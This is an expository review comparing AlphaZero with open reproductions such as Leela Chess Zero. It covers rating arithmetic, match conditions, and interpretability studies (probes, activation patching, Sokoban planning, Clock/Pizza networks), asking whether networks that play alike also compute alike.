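According to Leela Chess Zero's documentation, the engine misses relatively shallow tactics for its level of play. If AlphaZero did too, that would be consistent with the two engines' common design. But AlphaZero might not fail every position that Leela fails, because two agents may share a general weakness but need different positions to expose it, as with the ring attack in Go. A fair test set would therefore include failures found in several engines, and the tester would compare each engine's results on the positions that came from the others.

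### What AlphaZero's match with Stockfish implies

Puzzle scores do not reliably indicate playing strength. Monroe and Chalmers also trained a transformer with only 6 million parameters, which in policy-only mode solved 65.3% of the puzzles and had a rating of 2105. AlphaZero in value-only mode solved far more puzzles, 82.1%, but its rating was about 250 points lower, at 1853, according to figures they took from the first version of the DeepMind paper. Puzzles test whether a player can find the one decisive move, while most positions in a game have no such move.

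The best public evidence of AlphaZero's full strength is its match against Stockfish 8, as Silver and colleagues reported it in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost six. Its score was

(155 + 839/2) / 1,000 = 0.5745

Reversing the Elo formula gives the rating lead:

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.5745 / 0.4255) = 52 points

If the games were independent, the 95% interval runs from about 44 to 60 points. ChessBase reported 104 points, about twice what the score implies.

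The lead looks small for a match with 26 wins for every loss because, as Silver and colleagues point out, the many draws in high-level chess compress the Elo scale. Without the draws, AlphaZero's 155 wins out of 161 would imply a lead of about 565 points. For the same reason, the 515-point gap between AlphaZero and Leela in policy-only mode does not mean that they differ ten times as much in strength as AlphaZero and Stockfish 8. Agents without search make more mistakes, so they probably draw fewer games, which would compress their gap less.

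Equal strength is also weak evidence that two agents play alike. In the forum thread *Lc0 with latest test30 nets is vastly superior positionally*, a tester compared a T30 network with one from the earlier T10 run. The two networks had about the same rating, but T30 was much better on positional problems and worse on tactical ones. *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* gives an example with two unrelated engines, Stockfish and Leela. They played each opening twice with colours reversed, and White won both games in seven of these pairs. The engines' scores in those pairs were identical, but Stockfish took 62 moves on average to win and Leela took 134.

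### Hardware and time

AlphaZero's lead of 52 points applies only to the conditions of that match. In the earlier 100-game match, which Silver and colleagues reported in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. That is a score of 64%, or a lead of 100 points, with an interval of roughly 68 to 134, which does not overlap with the interval for the longer match.

The conditions probably account for much of the difference. According to chess24, critics of the first match objected that Stockfish had too little memory for storing its analysis, an unusual number of processor cores and a fixed minute per move, which kept it from managing its own time. For the second match, DeepMind gave Stockfish 44 cores, 32 gigabytes of memory instead of one, endgame tablebases and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised processors in both matches.

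There is no neutral way to give the two programs equal resources. Stockfish cannot use the processors that AlphaZero needs, and AlphaZero would be very slow on Stockfish's processors. If both programs searched the same number of positions, AlphaZero would have a large advantage, because it uses far more computation on each one. DeepMind gave the programs equal time on different hardware, and Stockfish searched about 1,000 times as many positions per second in the 2018 match.

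According to the chess.com thread *alpha zero simulation match in tcec*, the Top Chess Engine Championship simulated AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish, with Leela in AlphaZero's place. Stockfish 8 searched 875 positions for each one that Leela searched. This reproduced the ratio from 2017, when Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero searched 80,000. At the time of the post, Leela was about 100 points ahead, the same as AlphaZero's lead in 2017.

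This agreement is less impressive than it seems. The simulation used the speed ratio from 2017, but Stockfish had four gigabytes of memory and tablebases, and each side had only ten minutes plus ten seconds per move. With the longer time limits of 2018, AlphaZero's lead was only half as large. Matching the ratio also does not fix the absolute amount of search, and the two engines might improve at different rates with more time.

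Comparing AlphaZero directly with Leela raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Ruoss and colleagues gave both agents 400 visits, but Leela's network had about four times as many parameters, so equal visits did not mean equal computation. Leela was still faster in a speed test on random opening positions, taking 116 milliseconds per move to AlphaZero's 293, possibly because of differences in the software.

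### Ratings from different pools

An Elo rating describes a player's results against a particular group of opponents. Only differences within that group are meaningful, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer was rated 2299 against bots on Lichess and 2895 against humans there, a difference of almost 600 points for one network. The researchers suggest that the two groups' ratings may have diverged because humans rarely play bots on the site, and that humans resign lost positions that the transformer might fail to win against a bot.

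AlphaZero's ratings also changed when Ruoss and colleagues revised their paper.

| AlphaZero mode | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1620 | 1777 |
| Value only | 1853 | 1992 |
| Search, 400 visits | 2502 | 2470 |

The benefit of search over value-only mode fell from 649 points to 478 in the later version, most likely because that version added Leela to the opponents. Even the gaps between modes of one agent therefore depend on which other agents are in the tournament.

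Leela's own training charts use yet another scale. According to the Leela Chess Zero FAQ, the chart sets random play at zero, and matches between successive networks tend to exaggerate progress. The weak network that Haque and colleagues tested, which had 60 updates, was rated 1717 on a self-play scale, so its rating can't be compared directly with AlphaZero's 1777 in policy-only mode.

### Whether Leela overtook AlphaZero in 2020

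Haque and colleagues, citing the Leela project's own website, state that Leela surpassed AlphaZero's published playing strength in 2020. AlphaZero was not available for a match, so the claim must be based on an indirect comparison through Stockfish 8 or another common opponent.

Rating lists show how unreliable such comparisons are. Zhou and Riis quote ratings from August 2021 of 3375 for Stockfish 8 and 3336 for Leela. Adding AlphaZero's 52-point lead over Stockfish to Stockfish's rating gives AlphaZero 3427, 91 points more than Leela. Yet they also report that Leela matched AlphaZero's performance against Stockfish 8 on comparable hardware. The listed ratings may come from games on hardware that suited Leela less well.

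The tournament by Ruoss and colleagues is much stronger evidence, because the two agents played in the same event. With 400 visits each, T82 was 388 points ahead of an AlphaZero network from 2020. Leela had therefore very likely passed AlphaZero by 2024, at least at that small search budget. The result does not show when this happened, because T82 was a later network than those of 2020.

The most faithful reproduction of AlphaZero may be an older Leela network that the project replaced long ago, since surpassing AlphaZero's strength does not make Leela more faithful to it.

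### Checkpoints of equal strength

A tester can choose a published Leela checkpoint that is about as strong as AlphaZero. If this checkpoint disagrees with AlphaZero as often as a much stronger Leela network does, the stronger network's better play cannot be the main reason for its disagreements.

Outsiders can make the match approximately, using an opponent that both sides have in common. Monroe and Chalmers placed their own agents on the DeepMind scale by playing 1,000 games with each against Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer. A tester could do the same with a series of T30 checkpoints. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's ratings correspond to the following scores against that transformer, whose rating is 2299:

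| AlphaZero mode | Rating difference | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | −522 | 5% |
| Value only | −307 | 15% |
| Search, 400 visits | +171 | 73% |

These targets are approximate, because AlphaZero's ratings come from its games against all the agents in the tournament, not just this one. Meeting all three is still harder than matching a single rating, because a checkpoint could match AlphaZero with search but have a better policy head and a worse value head. AlphaZero gains 215 points from using its value head instead of its policy head, while T82 gains only 126. If no checkpoint meets all three targets, the open run probably differs from AlphaZero in the relative strength of its two heads.

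If a T30 checkpoint matched AlphaZero's puzzle score and tournament rating, the tester would then need an unrelated engine that also matched both, and would compare the three agents' errors puzzle by puzzle. If AlphaZero shared many more errors with T30 than with the unrelated engine, neither playing strength nor puzzle difficulty could easily explain the difference. This comparison requires AlphaZero's answers to individual puzzles, which only DeepMind can supply.

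A checkpoint can also match AlphaZero's strength without having the same knowledge. An early T82 network might be as strong as a fully trained AlphaZero because its better design offsets its shorter training. It could still lack knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training and compensate with other strengths, much as the T10 and T30 networks reached similar ratings with different strengths. A fully trained network of AlphaZero's size, such as a late T30 checkpoint, would be a safer choice, even if its rating were slightly further from AlphaZero's.

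## Internal findings compared between closed originals and open reproductions

To find out whether a Leela checkpoint that plays like AlphaZero also computes its moves the same way, researchers have to run the same internal study on both networks. Outsiders can study the open network themselves, but they need the closed system's owner to publish results for the other. DeepMind has published such a study of AlphaZero's chess network, and Hammersborg and Strümke repeated part of it on Leela's T30. In most other cases, researchers have studied the internals of only the open network.

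### Probes on AlphaZero's 20 blocks

McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games, represents the concepts that human players use. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation rules, such as scores for king safety and mobility, and wrote another 116, including whether a player can capture the enemy queen.

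Each of the network's 20 blocks outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept on every block, and repeated this for checkpoints from the whole training run. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe calculates

g(z) = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the block's output, w contains one weight for each of its 16,384 numbers, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training reduces the squared difference between g(z) and the right answer (0 or 1), plus a penalty of λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|) on the size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to detect the concept from a small part of the block's output and has little capacity to compute the concept itself. For concepts with a range of values, the probe leaves out σ.

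The positions came from 100,000 human games. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers balanced the positions so that half had the concept and half did not, and used the score

s = 2 × accuracy − 1

Guessing scores 0, 90% accuracy scores 0.8 and perfect accuracy scores 1. For the other concepts they used

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average true value. If three positions have true values of −2, 0 and 2 and the probe predicts −1, 0 and 1, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so r² is 0.75.

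One control trained probes on the raw input to measure how much the network's own computation adds. The other trained probes to predict random numbers, to test whether a probe could fit any target.

From training step 64,000 onwards, probes of AlphaZero's activations after the tenth block predicted Stockfish's total evaluation with an r² above 0.75. The r² was very low early in training, so the later accuracy came from what the network had learned and not from the probe alone. Many concepts became easier to predict from the activations starting at about step 32,000, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing quickly.

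Scores for check and for capturing the queen rose over the first few blocks, which fits the convolutional design, since the network needs several blocks to compute a bishop's long diagonal moves. Three other concepts (threats in general, difference in material and imbalance between piece types) were easiest to read in an early block and much harder to read in later ones. Later blocks may discard this information or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A few concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour squares as a player's bishop, had low scores in every block.

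McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation rules can ignore an imminent capture because its search will find it, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes the capture into account.

A high probe score shows that a block contains information about a concept, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have found something that usually accompanies the concept.

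### A second AlphaZero run

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run and found that the concepts developed in much the same way. They published plots of this result but no number for how closely the runs matched. If they numbered the runs in the order of their opening table, one run prefers the Berlin and the other 3...a6. In that case, networks with different opening preferences can have similar concept plots.

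The second run gives outsiders a retraining baseline for an internal measure, against which they can judge T30's plots.

### The same probes on Leela's T30

Hammersborg and Strümke trained probes on each of T30's 20 blocks at 12 checkpoints, spaced more closely early in training. They tested eight concepts and a control with random labels. The first concept T30 represented strongly was whether it was in check, followed soon afterwards by whether either queen was under threat. Concepts about pawns were stronger in the earlier blocks. For every concept, they saw a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results.

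They judged this by eye and gave no numerical comparison. They also describe their choice of penalties as McGrath's procedure, but the preprint of McGrath's study lists different values, and some of the concepts differ.

| | AlphaZero | Leela T30 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 209 | 8 |
| Mate threat | Opponent could mate in one if it were their turn | Checkmate is available |
| Material | Scores with a range of values | Whether the player has more pieces |
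| Contested open file | Both sides have a rook or queen on it | Both sides have a rook on it |
| Penalty λ, yes-or-no concepts | 0.01 or 0.1 | 0.01 or 0.001 |
| Choice of λ | Best on separate validation positions | Higher of the two reported scores |

A smaller penalty lets a probe use more of the block's output, so T30 could score higher than AlphaZero even if the two networks were equally informative. The definition of a mate threat is also unclear, because the list of concepts doesn't specify which player can give checkmate, while the plot's caption attributes the threat to the opponent, as McGrath and colleagues do.

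The timing of the two training runs is not comparable either. The number of games between T30's checkpoints varies, and Hammersborg and Strümke state that they cannot map these checkpoints directly onto AlphaZero's. They can compare the order in which concepts appear, but they cannot tell whether T30 learned about queen threats at the same stage as AlphaZero.

If someone had found these eight concepts in T30 first and then claimed that AlphaZero had them too, all eight claims would have been right, by Hammersborg and Strümke's reading of the plots. But eight is a small sample. Even if such claims were wrong 31% of the time, eight in a row would be right about once in 20 attempts. The eight are also not independent, because two pairs of them differ only in whose queen or whose pawns they describe. And Hammersborg and Strümke set out to replicate results they already knew, which is easier than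 predicting new ones.

Most of the eight concepts are also basic. Any strong chess network probably has to work out whether the king is in check, so finding this in both networks is weak evidence that they are especially alike. A better test would compare less obvious results, such as the drop in scores for threats and imbalance in AlphaZero's later blocks. Neither concept is among the eight, and the T30 study reduced material to a yes-or-no question.

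### What a numerical comparison would need

A fair comparison would use the same positions, concept definitions and probe settings for both networks. Outsiders could already probe T30 for all 209 concepts, but they would need the numbers behind DeepMind's plots to compare the results.

The final networks are the best place to start, because comparing them avoids the problem of matching checkpoints. A simple measure is the average difference in score over all concepts and blocks:

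D = average of |s_AlphaZero − s_T30|

A tester could also compare the training runs, lining them up by playing strength or by the point where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation reaches half its final score.

As with move agreement, a tester would need two baselines, here from a second AlphaZero run and an unrelated chess network. The scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (retraining) becomes

(D_unrelated − D_T30) / (D_unrelated − D_retraining)

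Suppose the two AlphaZero runs differ by 0.03 on average and T30 differs from AlphaZero by 0.05. T30 then scores 0.83 if an unrelated network differs by 0.15, but only 0.33 if that network differs by 0.06, even though T30's plots look the same in both cases. Hammersborg and Strümke had no unrelated network for comparison, so their result fits either case.

With 30,000 test positions and 90% accuracy, the standard error of a yes-or-no score is about 0.0035, so random error would be a minor problem. The choice of concepts matters more. Many of the 209 concepts are variants of each other, such as middlegame and endgame versions of the same concept, so a tester should group related concepts before calculating a margin of error.

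The tester would also have to keep the conditions constant, because even a single network can rely on different layers under different conditions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. Litman removed each attention head (a component that moves information between squares) in turn and measured the effect on the network's score for a move. When the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered for knight forks increased by 0.88 layers, even though the weights did not change.

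### A looser comparison with Hex

In the board game Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed an open AlphaZero-style Hex agent for nine concepts at 21 checkpoints. As a control, they shuffled the cells in the same random way on every board, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. They subtracted the probes' accuracy on these scrambled boards from their accuracy on the original boards.

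Concepts that could win the game at once were easiest to read in the last layers, and those that would help only later were easiest to read in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues, again judging by eye, saw a similar pattern in McGrath's chess plots, where being in check was clearest in higher blocks and material imbalance in lower ones. Their informal sorting of the chess concepts leaves out general threats, which are arguably short-term but peak in an early block.

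If the pattern is real, it weakens the case for a special resemblance between T30 and AlphaZero. Two networks that play different games would share it, so it may be common to AlphaZero-style agents, or even to deep networks that choose moves.

The Hex researchers also tested whether the agent could use each concept, by building positions in which it had to play the right moves to avoid losing. The agent, playing with search, began to improve on these tests before the probes began to improve, which suggests that search found the concepts first and the network learned them from it. Hammersborg and Strümke did not run such tests on T30.

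### Look-ahead inside Leela's T82

The most detailed evidence about how a Leela network chooses its moves comes from T82, the 15-layer transformer. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network considers future moves within a single evaluation, without search. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

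The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that T82 solved but a much smaller Leela network did not. They then made a small change to each position, such as removing a pawn, that made the solution wrong but barely affected the small network's output. Simple pattern recognition would therefore probably miss why the change mattered.

The first experiment used activation patching. The researchers ran T82 on the original position but replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the correct move became much less likely, that square must have held information the network needed. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most important of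 the 61 other squares reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

The second experiment looked at attention heads, of which T82 has 360. One head in layer 12 often moved information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 connections between squares. Removing only the connection that carried this information reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, equivalent to a probability falling from 50% to at most 18%. Removing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

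Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested this way. The network seems to use these heads to work out what the piece will do after it lands.

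Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. After layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the interventions changed the network's choice of move. But it applies to a narrow set of positions. The researchers selected hard puzzles that T82 solves, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%.

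*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles on the same network. Probes could still predict the fifth move fairly well, but the seventh only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz also tested 609 positions in which T82 gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the follow-up to one move often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one line.

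The mechanism depends heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's landing square and the third move went elsewhere, especially if the line ended in checkmate. When the three moves landed on three different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. Sandmann and colleagues later reran the look-ahead tests on puzzles whose solutions the network finds in a middle layer and then overrides.

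### Whether AlphaZero's network looks ahead

No one appears to have published a matching study of AlphaZero. The closest evidence is a probe by McGrath and colleagues that predicts from the network's activations whether the opponent could give checkmate if it were their turn. The probe's score rises throughout the network, and they conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead. They also broke down each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns. One pattern in the third layer counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square.

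These results show that AlphaZero's network represents some of the opponent's possible moves, but not whether it represents its own follow-up to the opponent's reply or whether changing such a representation would change its move.

There is some reason to expect that it does, because T82 learned from the search results of an earlier Leela model and AlphaZero learned from its own, so both were trained to predict where a search would end up. But T82 is much stronger than AlphaZero when neither uses search, and better look-ahead could be part of the reason.

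The specific mechanism cannot carry over to AlphaZero, which has no attention heads to move information across the board in one step. Each of its residual blocks contains two convolutions that each reach one square in every direction, so information needs at least four blocks to travel seven squares. If AlphaZero represents its third move, it must connect that move to the first in a different way.

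T30 would be a better network to test because its activations are laid out like a chessboard, as AlphaZero's are, so researchers could use activation patching on it square by square. If the square where the third move lands mattered in T30 as well, look-ahead would have appeared in both kinds of network, and a claim about AlphaZero would no longer depend only on evidence from the transformer.

DeepMind has since also searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players may not have, using a method that outsiders could try on T30. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's search to find promising plans, then looked for the simplest direction in the network's activations that distinguished positions along those plans from those along alternative plans. They kept the concepts that another AI agent could learn and that contained information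 missing from human games. Four top grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying example positions.

The directions would be meaningless in T30 because separately trained networks arrange their activations differently, but the example positions can still be used. If T30 also grouped these positions together and distinguished them from similar ones, that would be better evidence of internal fidelity than another probe for check, because Schut and colleagues chose these concepts for being unusual.

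### Retraining DeepMind's Sokoban agent

Outside chess, the closest parallel is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind described a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. The network solved more puzzles when it had extra time steps for computation before its first move, and they argued from this behaviour that it plans.

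Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained and released their own version of DeepMind's agent, closely following the published design and training method. They tested it on the same puzzles DeepMind used so that the results would be comparable. It reproduced the main behaviour. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps.

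The shared benefit from thinking steps is a more specific match than a similar success rate would be. A network without memory could not benefit from these steps, because it would calculate the same output each time it was given the unchanged puzzle. But other networks with memory might also benefit, so the result does not single out DeepMind's design.

The researchers found what they call a plan inside the network. A linear probe of its activations could predict which way the agent would next push a box from each square of the grid, with more than 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe would give a different direction, to see whether the agent would follow it.

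| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Agent followed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probes predicted the agent's direction and the next box quite well, but changing the activations they read had little effect. The same could be true of some concepts that the chess probes found in AlphaZero and T30, since neither study changed activations to test them.

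In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained another agent with the same design, but gave it a symbolic version of the board instead of an image. It also benefited from extra thinking time. Their probes also found the future directions of the boxes and the agent, and they could steer the agent by changing these representations. The two studies share an author but examined separately trained networks.

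Bush and colleagues describe the network forming its plan through a process like a search, which works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets and drops routes that turn out to be blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that their network compares several complete or partial plans and picks the one with the highest value, though they have low confidence in this negative result. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because a network could revise a bad plan without comparing it with another.

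Both teams studied only networks they had trained themselves, so nobody has confirmed that DeepMind's original network contains the plan. It is fairly safe to claim that it does, because the same kind of plan appeared in both retrained agents. Taufeeque and colleagues also found one in a network with a different design and no memory, so the plan does not seem to depend on the details of the original. It would be much riskier to claim that DeepMind's network performs search, since the two open studies do not agree about search.

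One of the internal findings can also be seen in the agent's play. Taufeeque's agent sometimes walks in circles near the start of a puzzle before making a push it cannot undo. The plan decoded with probes changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the agent seems to use them to gain time for planning. The researchers think this is why DeepMind's agent benefited from thinking steps, which would give it the same extra time without the walking. Anyone with recordings of DeepMind's agent could check whether it also walks in circles, without needing its weights.

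## Networks that behave alike but compute differently

When researchers have the weights of every network they compare, they can check directly whether similar behaviour comes from similar computation. Such studies show how closely behaviour can match when the computation differs, and what kind of test detects the difference. Most of them use small networks or language models, so they do not show how often game agents that play alike also compute alike.

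### Two ways to do the same sum

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because the count restarts at 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. They compared a standard network with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers the same weight. Both networks got every sum right.

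Each network represents the numbers as points on circles. The standard network adds the angles of the two points, like turning a clock hand, and Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. The network with fixed attention finds the midpoint between the two points. The midpoints for any one answer all lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can work out the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint. They call this the Pizza algorithm because the areas around the lines look like pizza slices.

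The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer c for the sum a + b:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is 1 when a and b are equal. When they are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet, and the factor is close to 0. If w is 1/59 of a full turn and the numbers are 29 apart, the factor is about 0.03, so the right answer scores only slightly higher than the wrong ones. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. With only one circle left, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

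A tester could distinguish the two networks from their scores, but not from their answers alone. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in the correct answer's score is not due to the gap between a and b. The result was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. In chess, a published move corresponds to the answer, and a published prior to the scores. A few thousand of AlphaZero's priors could therefore reveal differences that its moves do not show.

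Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of fixed and learned attention in their networks. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to learn Pizza, those with mostly learned attention tended to learn Clock, and some in between appeared to be hybrids. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Going from AlphaZero's convolutions to T82's attention is a much larger change in design than varying this mix.

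### One hundred language models with the same test score

Networks with the same design can also differ. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer.

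All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Two models with 84% accuracy would agree on about 72% if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the two wrong labels. The observed agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.75, which would be impressive for an open reproduction.

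McCoy and colleagues then gave the models sentence pairs designed to catch a shortcut. A model that only checks whether the sentences share their words will conclude that if the doctor visited the lawyer, the lawyer visited the doctor. On the pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the models were very different:

| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
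| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase after the subject | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The models that did well on these pairs appear to use sentence structure, while the others relied on something close to a list of the words, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). The paper also cites a study by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped models by whether their weights can be connected by a path along which performance stays good. Grouping the models by their scores on the shortcut pairs gave essentially the same groups. A behavioural test had therefore detected an internal difference that the standard test had missed.

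The last row of the table shows that an unusual test is not always useful. Almost every model failed on passive sentences, so those pairs could not distinguish between the models.

All 100 models started from the same BERT weights, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that models would vary even more if BERT itself were retrained each time. AlphaZero and Leela share no weights. AlphaZero's published games also resemble the standard test more than the shortcut pairs, because nobody chose their positions to distinguish two ways of computing a move.

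### Nearly equal probabilities

Publishing priors would help, but even very similar probabilities can come from different representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study networks that compute a list of numbers f(x) for each input x and turn it into probabilities by comparing it with another list g(y) for each label y:

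p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and a technical condition holds, their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. Anyone could then convert a linear probe for one network into an equally good probe for the other.

This guarantee disappears when the probabilities are close but not identical. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of networks and made their probabilities more alike, reducing the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference) from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity of their representations stayed at about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both networks in a pair gave nearly all the probability to the same label but arranged the unlikely labels differently, which barely affects the KL divergence.

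Two training runs of an image classifier showed a similar rearrangement. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses, although both performed about equally well. This example is less persuasive than the proof, because the classifier had to fit ten classes into two dimensions and the two networks' probabilities were not very close.

A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shows how much a probe's performance can drop. They trained a teacher network to recognise 33 classes of birds and 33 attributes, such as crest colour. They then trained student networks to imitate only the teacher's class outputs. Some students minimised the KL divergence, while others matched the teacher's logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities.

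| Network | Classes correct | Attributes correct, using a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student that matched probabilities | 93% | 6% |
| Student that matched logits (absolute differences) | 92% | 75% |
| Student that matched logits (squared differences) | 92% | 72% |

Guessing would get 3% of the attributes right. The first student did not have the attributes found in the teacher, even though it was slightly better at recognising the birds, so finding them in the teacher would not show that the student had them too.

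Logits preserve more because they give unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. If one chess network gives a bad move a prior of 0.1% and another gives it 0.001%, the move adds only 0.0005 to the total variation distance between them, but their log probabilities for it differ by 4.6. A comparison with AlphaZero's priors should therefore include a logarithmic measure. The priors printed in *Game Changer* are too coarse for such a measure because they are rounded to a hundredth of a percentage point.

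Both studies cover only the last representation before the output, so even if the priors matched perfectly, their proofs would not show what happens in AlphaZero's tenth block. The students also learned by copying outputs, whereas Leela learned from its own games, as AlphaZero did. Sharing a training process may produce more similar representations than copying does.

### Evidence that separate networks converge

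These results prove that networks with the same behaviour can compute it differently, but not that they usually do. Several recent studies have found that separately trained networks have a lot in common.

One of them, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. In both, each neuron responds to numbers in a regular pattern around the circle, which narrows the answer down to a group of candidates. The network combines groups with different spacings until one answer stands out. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which two remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

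McCracken and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers and in simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers. So whether the Clock and Pizza networks "compute alike" depends on how detailed the claim is. The claim that a network combines groups of candidates would transfer from one to the other, but the claim that it adds angles would not. Likewise, a claim that AlphaZero's network considers its next move is safer than a claim about how it passes that information between squares.

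Convergence also appears in larger networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how widely 162 trained vision models share the dimensions of their representations. The average score was 0.196, compared with 0.031 for a representation built from the input alone. Untrained networks also shared some structure, but it was very different from the structure shared by trained models, so most of the convergence must come from training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in language models trained from four seeds. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) cites evidence that independently trained versions of GPT-2 contain some neurons with the same meaning.

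*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) suggests why networks can look alike in some studies and different in others. Two networks trained from different seeds may learn the same features but store them along different directions, so the features match only after a rotation. If so, findings about activations should transfer better than findings about individual weights. The evidence comes from a toy transformer and a small language model. Finding the rotation requires activations from both networks, which outsiders do not have for AlphaZero. Without them, outsiders could still claim that AlphaZero represents a threat to the queen, but not identify which direction in its activations does so.

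The tools researchers use to find features can also create false differences between networks. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another network's activations into a long list of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained such autoencoders with new seeds. With 512 features, 91.8% had a match in the retrained version, but with 32,768 features only 54.5% did. If a researcher found that 45% of T30's features had no match in AlphaZero, the autoencoders alone might account for it.

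Even a single network may have several equally good explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could examine every part of it. They tested two algorithms as explanations by changing a step in each algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checking whether the results still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and each fitted several different parts of the network.

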